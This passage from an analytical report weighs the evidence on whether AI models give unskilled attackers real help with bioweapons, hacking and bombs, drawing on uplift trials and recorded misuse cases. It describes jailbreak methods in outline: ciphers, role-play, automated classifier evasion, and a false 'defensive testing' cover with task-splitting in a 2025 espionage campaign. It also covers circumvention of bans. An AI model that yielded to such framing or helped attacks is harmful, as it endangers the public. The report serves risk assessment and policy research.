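Much of the improvement comes from stronger models being better at decoding requests. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguised the request in some kind of code, which the weaker models often failed to decode. When Zhu and colleagues examined the answers of three models, they found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.79). Role-play and other jailbreaks that don't use codes reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy considerably, but reduced the stronger models' accuracy by less than 10%. Low-skill users mostly use plain-language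 jailbreaks, so they would probably lose little accuracy with the stronger models. But they still have to get an answer, and most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

The two studies may disagree about stronger models because they used different jailbreaks. In the earlier study, the largest losses in accuracy came from attacks in which a second AI model rewrote the request. A strong model can decode a cipher that a weak one can't, but it can't recover a detail that the rewriting removed. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to change the question itself, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

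A jailbreak can become better at evading classifiers without making the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues ran the automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute had announced in February 2026. It got at least 92% of a small set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. They concluded that developers shouldn't count on lost accuracy when arguing that a model is safe. This conclusion is more credible because Anthropic would benefit from the opposite one.

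Jailbreaks still make models perform somewhat worse on harder work. Averaged across the models, they lowered scores by 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a longer task that the model had to carry out by itself, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training fell by an average of 40%. Multiple-choice questions may also overstate how useful a model's help would be, because the right answer is always among the options. A person following a long procedure has no such list and needs every important step to be right.

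### 153 novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

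The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all four hours of training in how to use AI. They then assigned them at random to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked with a harmless virus on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions or human help. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

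| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

In the main result, shown in the first row, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

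The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against an enormous benefit than against a moderate one.

Several secondary results favoured AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and grew cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended regularly, the difference in growing cells was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but this was one of many comparisons, and a few such results can appear by chance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

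After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, the research group behind the trial, wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the results gave it some confidence that there was no large effect, which is a fair reading for mid-2025 models.

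In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift in laboratory work, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely. This prediction is a judgement, but it shows why a laboratory result can't serve directly as an estimate of risk.

Safeguards probably don't explain the weak result. The models ran without their safety classifiers, and the individual tasks were ordinary laboratory work that a model would be unlikely to refuse. A person who jailbroke the same models would therefore probably have got no more help than these novices did. The trial also provided materials and a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain and set up.

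### Whether the model or the novice was at fault

Laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing something or watching someone else do it. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Heavier AI users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and the AI group became less convinced of AI's usefulness over the weeks. In their pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) also argue that a lack of skill often holds an untrained person back more than a lack of knowledge.

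But the models had also given bad advice. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research organisation. They re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for the DNA assembly task, the only one in which the AI group had a lower success rate than the internet group. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials, a problem a model could in principle solve for them.

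According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used the wrong ones in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) finished the task. The original records had suggested that 56 of the 60 chose correctly, which made poor laboratory skills look like the main obstacle.

If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose well may have been more capable in other ways. It still suggests that bad advice and a lack of practical skill both mattered. Correct advice might have roughly doubled the number who succeeded, but more than half would still have failed in the laboratory.

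Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer poorly written questions better. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to what a novice could do with a current model. Better models might also help people work out what went wrong in the laboratory, a possibility the calculation above leaves out. Researchers would need to repeat the whole trial with current models to find out how much of the practical barrier remains.

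### Help with written problems

The same generation of models helped novices far more with problems that required no laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people eight sets of difficult biology problems, from multiple-choice questions to coding tasks that took up to 13 hours. Novices answered about 5% correctly with only the internet and more than 17% when they also had AI.

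Novices' accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is a large improvement. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted, novices with AI scored higher than the experts. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that AI gave novices expert-level skill. The AI often scored higher alone than when a novice used it. On one set, the best model scored 60.5% by itself, while novices with AI scored 42.2%. Some novices probably rejected correct answers because they couldn't tell which ones to trust.

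AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, for which Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the most important scientific paper. They suspect this removed much of AI's advantage, since nobody had to find the paper. If they are right, AI helps with such tasks partly by finding the right source quickly, and it would help people less if they already had good references.

In the written trial, AI raised the odds of success on the written and coding problems by a factor of 4.16. In the laboratory trial, it raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.8 for growing cells, the task where it seemed to help most, and the odds of success on the full core sequence were slightly lower with AI. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed in difficulty as well as in kind.

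Some of Anthropic's own trials also found uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one that found an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4, and Zhang and colleagues describe the company's Claude 4 trials as showing notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. Novices in the laboratory trial had access to the same series of models. An Anthropic laboratory trial in 2025 found no evidence of uplift, but it had only eight participants.

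Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory.

### Hacking trials and how fast they went out of date

The first large trial of AI help with hacking didn't find much benefit for novices, although AI might be expected to help them more with a task that needs no laboratory. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants attempted three practice attacks on computer systems, and half of them could use AI chatbots.

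Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Novices benefited most on the first few questions, which suggests that AI helped them more with starting than with finishing.

RAND then tried the same challenges on newer AI. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, a program that lets an Anthropic model write and run commands itself, with models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions with no useful hacking knowledge, and otherwise stepped in mainly when a process got stuck.

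Participants in the first trial had up to eight hours, and even the technical ones mostly failed the harder challenges. A few months later, RAND concluded that anyone able to install the program could solve them. The newer models were more capable, but the change from a chatbot to an agent may have mattered just as much. A novice using a chatbot has to understand the advice, type the commands and deal with the errors, whereas an agent does all of this itself.

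In the second study, RAND's own researchers ran the agent, not novices, and they may have noticed problems that a beginner would miss. The practice systems also had known weaknesses and nobody defending them, so a real company's network could be much harder to attack. Sperisen and colleagues point out that AI may help defenders too. Even so, the weak result from 2025 is no longer good evidence that novices who use AI can't hack.

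Data from one contest suggest that skilled people gain more from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that, among 1,078 teams, experienced teams using AI agents did much better than those without, while the results for less-skilled teams were weaker. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. The contest also ranked teams against each other, whereas a novice attacker may only need to reach a fixed standard.

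### How often safeguards stopped people

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the novices with AI gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards, and they conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. That conclusion goes too far, because the figure doesn't measure the share of novices who could jailbreak a model. It comes from an AI analysis of what participants had written, and someone who didn't mention a refusal may not have had one. The questions came from tests of biological knowledge and skill, and a model could answer many of them without breaking any rule.

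Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that the leading closed models frequently blocked more openly risky requests, those involving dangerous viruses or research that someone could misuse. The study tested AI agents without human participants, so nobody could rephrase a request or try another model.

The hacking trial offers the most direct evidence on how refusals affect ordinary users. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people (about one in five of everyone who used AI) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues found that refusals made people less efficient, but they didn't compare these participants with others using a model without safeguards, so it is unknown how much the safeguards reduced the uplift.

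Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. The laboratory trial gives this idea some support, since wrong advice seems to have wasted a great deal of the novices' time. But a developer who deliberately gave wrong answers would also mislead legitimate scientists whose requests looked suspicious. This could do serious damage, because filters have often blocked harmless biology questions.

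### Why uplift differs between biology, hacking and explosives

How much AI helps a novice seems to depend on how much of the task it can do alone. In hacking, an agent can try a command, see what happens and correct its own mistakes, so the user's lack of skill matters less. In a laboratory, a more capable model can improve the plan and the troubleshooting, but the novice still has to carry out each step and describe the result to it accurately.

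Mistakes also waste less time in hacking than in biology. A failed command may take a few seconds, while a failed step in the laboratory can take days. Even if a jailbreak gives equally accurate answers in both subjects, it could give a novice far more practical ability in hacking. AI is therefore likely to raise the risk from low-skill attackers sooner in hacking than in biology.

There is much less evidence on explosives. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but does not cover explosives. The bomb squad commander's review in the GAO test suggests that chatbots can give accurate instructions, but that test had no control group and no novices. Making a device is physical work, so the biology trial is a reason not to assume that accurate answers would be enough, though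 explosives may not be as hard for a beginner as virology.

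## What recorded attacks show about AI and unskilled attackers

Trials can show how much AI helps volunteers, but not whether people who intend harm use it or succeed because of it. The evidence on those questions comes from a few recorded attacks. Most of the best-documented attackers were not beginners, and in several cases it is unclear whether they had to bypass any safeguards.

| Case | Attacker's skill | Safeguards | What AI added | Who says so |
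|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion, 2025 | Special Forces soldier | Probably little to bypass | Answers to planning questions, effect unknown | Police |
| Florida State University shooting, 2025 | Student | Missing, according to a lawsuit | Alleged advice and encouragement | Prosecutors and a victim's family |
| Boko Haram, 2023 to 2025 | Fighters with AI training | Sometimes bypassed | Reported gains, never measured | Former members |
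| Espionage campaign, 2025 | State-backed professionals | Bypassed by deception | 80–90% of the hands-on work | Anthropic |
| Ransomware sales, 2025 | Basic coding skills | Unclear | The malware itself | Anthropic |

### Las Vegas and Florida

On 1 January 2025 a Tesla Cybertruck loaded with fireworks exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself just before. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that Livelsberger, a US Army Special Forces master sergeant, had asked ChatGPT about explosives, fireworks and buying a phone anonymously. According to Police1, Sheriff Kevin McMahill told reporters this was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device.

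Police had the record of his questions, so there is little doubt that he used the chatbot, but it is much less clear whether it helped him. Fortune (2025) reports that the explosion caused seven minor injuries and almost no damage to the hotel. McMahill thought that Livelsberger had probably planned something worse and that the truck's steel sides had absorbed much of the force, but Livelsberger called it a stunt in his notes. As a Special Forces soldier, he also probably needed less help than a novice would. Some of his questions, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, would not be refused by any sensible safeguard. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) reports that experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was a cause for concern.

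Three months later a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised Ikner on where and when to find the most potential victims (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting*). In April 2026 Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI shares responsibility. In May the family of one victim sued the company, alleging that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages and that the chatbot "inflamed and encouraged" delusions (Gold, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*).

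These are one side's allegations, and they don't depend on a jailbreak. According to PBS, the family argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when a conversation might need a police investigation. Stronger refusals would address only part of that complaint, which is about monitoring. The suit also says Ikner asked when the area around the student union was busiest, which a student there could have learned by observing it. If the allegations are true, the encouragement may have mattered more than the information.

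*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a charge sheet on the November 2025 bombing in Delhi that reportedly says the main accused used both YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a device. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show that ChatGPT supplied anything the videos hadn't.

People plotting attacks may not need a jailbreak for many of their questions. ASIS International reports that when the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tested AI models with prompts drawn from real terrorism cases, the models refused only 57% of the time.

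### Boko Haram's trained users

The most detailed account of an armed group using chatbots comes from Antonia Juelich, a University of Cambridge researcher who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in northeastern Nigeria. The former members said both of the group's main factions used AI for help with weapons and tactics and to review attacks afterwards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

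The users had help from foreign operatives, some linked to Islamic State, who taught selected commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak models, and provided laptops. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 people. Each faction then set up a specialist unit that managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up to a commander or the unit. The jailbreak forums of 2023 worked similarly, with many people benefiting from the skill of a few.

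Former members said that the chatbots sometimes refused, but that trained users could work around refusals, ask their trainers for help or switch accounts. GAO's investigators had also succeeded by continuing after a refusal, but the factions had coaching and far more time.

How much the AI added is uncertain. Former members credited it with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. One recalled the group sending 200 fighters and losing 60, then learning from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. A commander might have drawn the same lesson from the losses. Juelich did not measure the improvement or claim that AI had enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. The interviewees also said the group was very enthusiastic about AI, which may have led them to give it too much credit. But members of two rival factions gave similar accounts of training and specialist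 units, so the reports of organised use are hard to dismiss.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

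The bypass was simple. The hackers claimed to work for legitimate security companies and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on their own. An amateur could invent the same cover story but would struggle to build the rest of the operation. The group had written software that ran several copies of Claude at once, kept track of the attack and passed results from one stage to the next.

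Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. These figures measure the labour the hackers saved rather than uplift, because a professional group could presumably have carried out many of the same intrusions with more staff and time. Claude also made mistakes that a beginner might have missed, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

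Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now "potentially" run attacks on this scale. This is a prediction about other attackers, so evidence from this campaign can't confirm it.

### Malware and extortion with less skill

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes a clearer low-skill case. A criminal with only basic coding skills used Claude to produce ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to others. The buyers may have needed even less skill than the seller. The case is good evidence that AI can replace programming ability, though the sales don't show how well the ransomware worked or how many people it harmed.

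In the same period, another criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to extort money from them. According to OODA Loop, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the case as one "sophisticated actor" doing work that had previously taken a team. News coverage often treats it instead as proof that anyone can now hack.

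Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes a stronger claim, arguing that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its best example is a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. The activist found and exploited a previously undocumented software flaw with Claude's help. But Anthropic doesn't say how skilled the activist was before using AI, and someone who builds a custom scanning tool and manages a team of AI agents may have started with considerable skill. The report also describes a group that included two undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company.

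Broader data give the claim some support. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity. It scored each account's risk from the user's intent and ability, the model's contribution and the potential harm. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. Low- and mid-skill users also increasingly asked for help inside networks they had already entered.

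The score measures how worrying an account looked, not whether an attack succeeded. Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which may have left out beginners who achieved little. If so, the sample would make skill look less important than it is.

### Why these cases are not a fair sample

A developer sees only what people do with its own models. It has no record of someone running an open-weight model privately, and it may never notice a user who disguises a request well enough. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Choosing cases this way favours ambitious operations over beginners' failed attempts to write working malware.

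Investigators usually search someone's chat history after an attack or an arrest, so police records are unlikely to include people who asked a chatbot a few questions, got poor answers and gave up. The records also leave out criminals who succeed without getting caught. Some of these gaps make AI look more dangerous than it is and others make it look less dangerous, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

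The number of recorded attacks involving AI can also rise simply because more people use chatbots. Suppose 40% of people use a chatbot to plan everyday things, and attackers do so at the same rate. About 40% of attackers will then leave a relevant chat log, even if the AI makes no difference to any attack. If everyday use doubles to 80%, the number of attacks "involving AI" will also double, without any increase in danger.

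This makes running totals difficult to interpret. Adam Hadley, founder of Tech Against Terrorism, counts more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths (quoted in WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CTC Sentinel* (2026)). Requiring operational help is stricter than counting every case with a chat log, but the deaths might still have happened without AI. To estimate its effect, researchers would have to compare how often these attacks succeeded, and how much harm they did, with similar attacks planned without it.

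### The argument from few incidents

Jailbreaks have been easy to find since late 2022, yet serious attacks that clearly depended on AI are rare. One possible explanation is that a lack of information was never the main obstacle. Few people want to commit mass violence, and those who do still need materials, practical skill and the nerve to go through with it.

CSIS notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and that groups prefer cheap methods they know will work. Untrained attackers often fail through stress or poor preparation, which a chatbot can't fix. CSIS therefore expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with a modest rise in the competence of lower-level attackers. The laboratory trial with novices also found that practical skill was a barrier. Even people with expertise can fail. A weapons team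 in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software, test-fired a rocket, apparently unsuccessfully, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

The other reading is that models have only recently become capable enough to be dangerous, so the quiet years are weak evidence about the coming ones. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can't give the same assurance about today's models. In hacking, the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. RAND's result with newer AI agents also supports this reading, and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in July that the high costs and restricted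 access that had kept many criminals from adopting AI were starting to ease.

There is no public record of a mass-casualty biological attack carried out with AI's help in the four years since ChatGPT's release. If such attacks happen at random, the rule of three applies, as it did to FAR.AI's unsuccessful searches, and four years without an attack rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about three every four years. If models became capable enough only six months ago, only those six months count, and the limit rises to about six attacks a year. Nobody seriously expects a rate that high, so the absence of attacks should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk.

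The first reading is more convincing for shootings and ordinary bombings, where attackers have long had effective methods and the recorded cases show little clear benefit from AI. The second is more convincing for hacking, where AI agents can now do much of the practical work. For biological weapons, recorded attacks provide little evidence for either reading. The biology users in Anthropic's 2026 report were working scientists, and the company does not claim that they intended harm.

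### What refusals and bans can still do

Safeguards that a determined person can break may still deter casual attackers. Recorded attacks can't show how often this happens, because there is no attack to record when someone gives up after a refusal.

There is better evidence that safeguards can reduce the quality of the help AI gives. One researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan risky experiments on bird flu. Classifiers blocked such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher had to use two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that most of the help they gave was clerical. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment is consistent with what those two models could do.

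A refusal can also alert a company to prohibited use. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a hidden service giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't operate. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later set the service to send sensitive biology requests to other, more permissive models. The French-speaking activist got around bans differently, by running the whole month-long campaign on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

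These operators had more skill and persistence than a casual user. Their quick return suggests that obstacles such as bans work least well against the people most able to cause harm, but it doesn't show that bans fail against everyone.

The value of the delay also depends on the kind of attack. Livelsberger questioned ChatGPT the day before renting the truck, which left some time to warn the police if anyone had recognised the danger. Hacking can leave much less time. One criminal group in Anthropic's 2026 report went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, while Anthropic needed ten days to map the full extent of the 2025 espionage campaign. A ban the next day would be too late to stop an attack that fast, so a safeguard has to block the request immediately.
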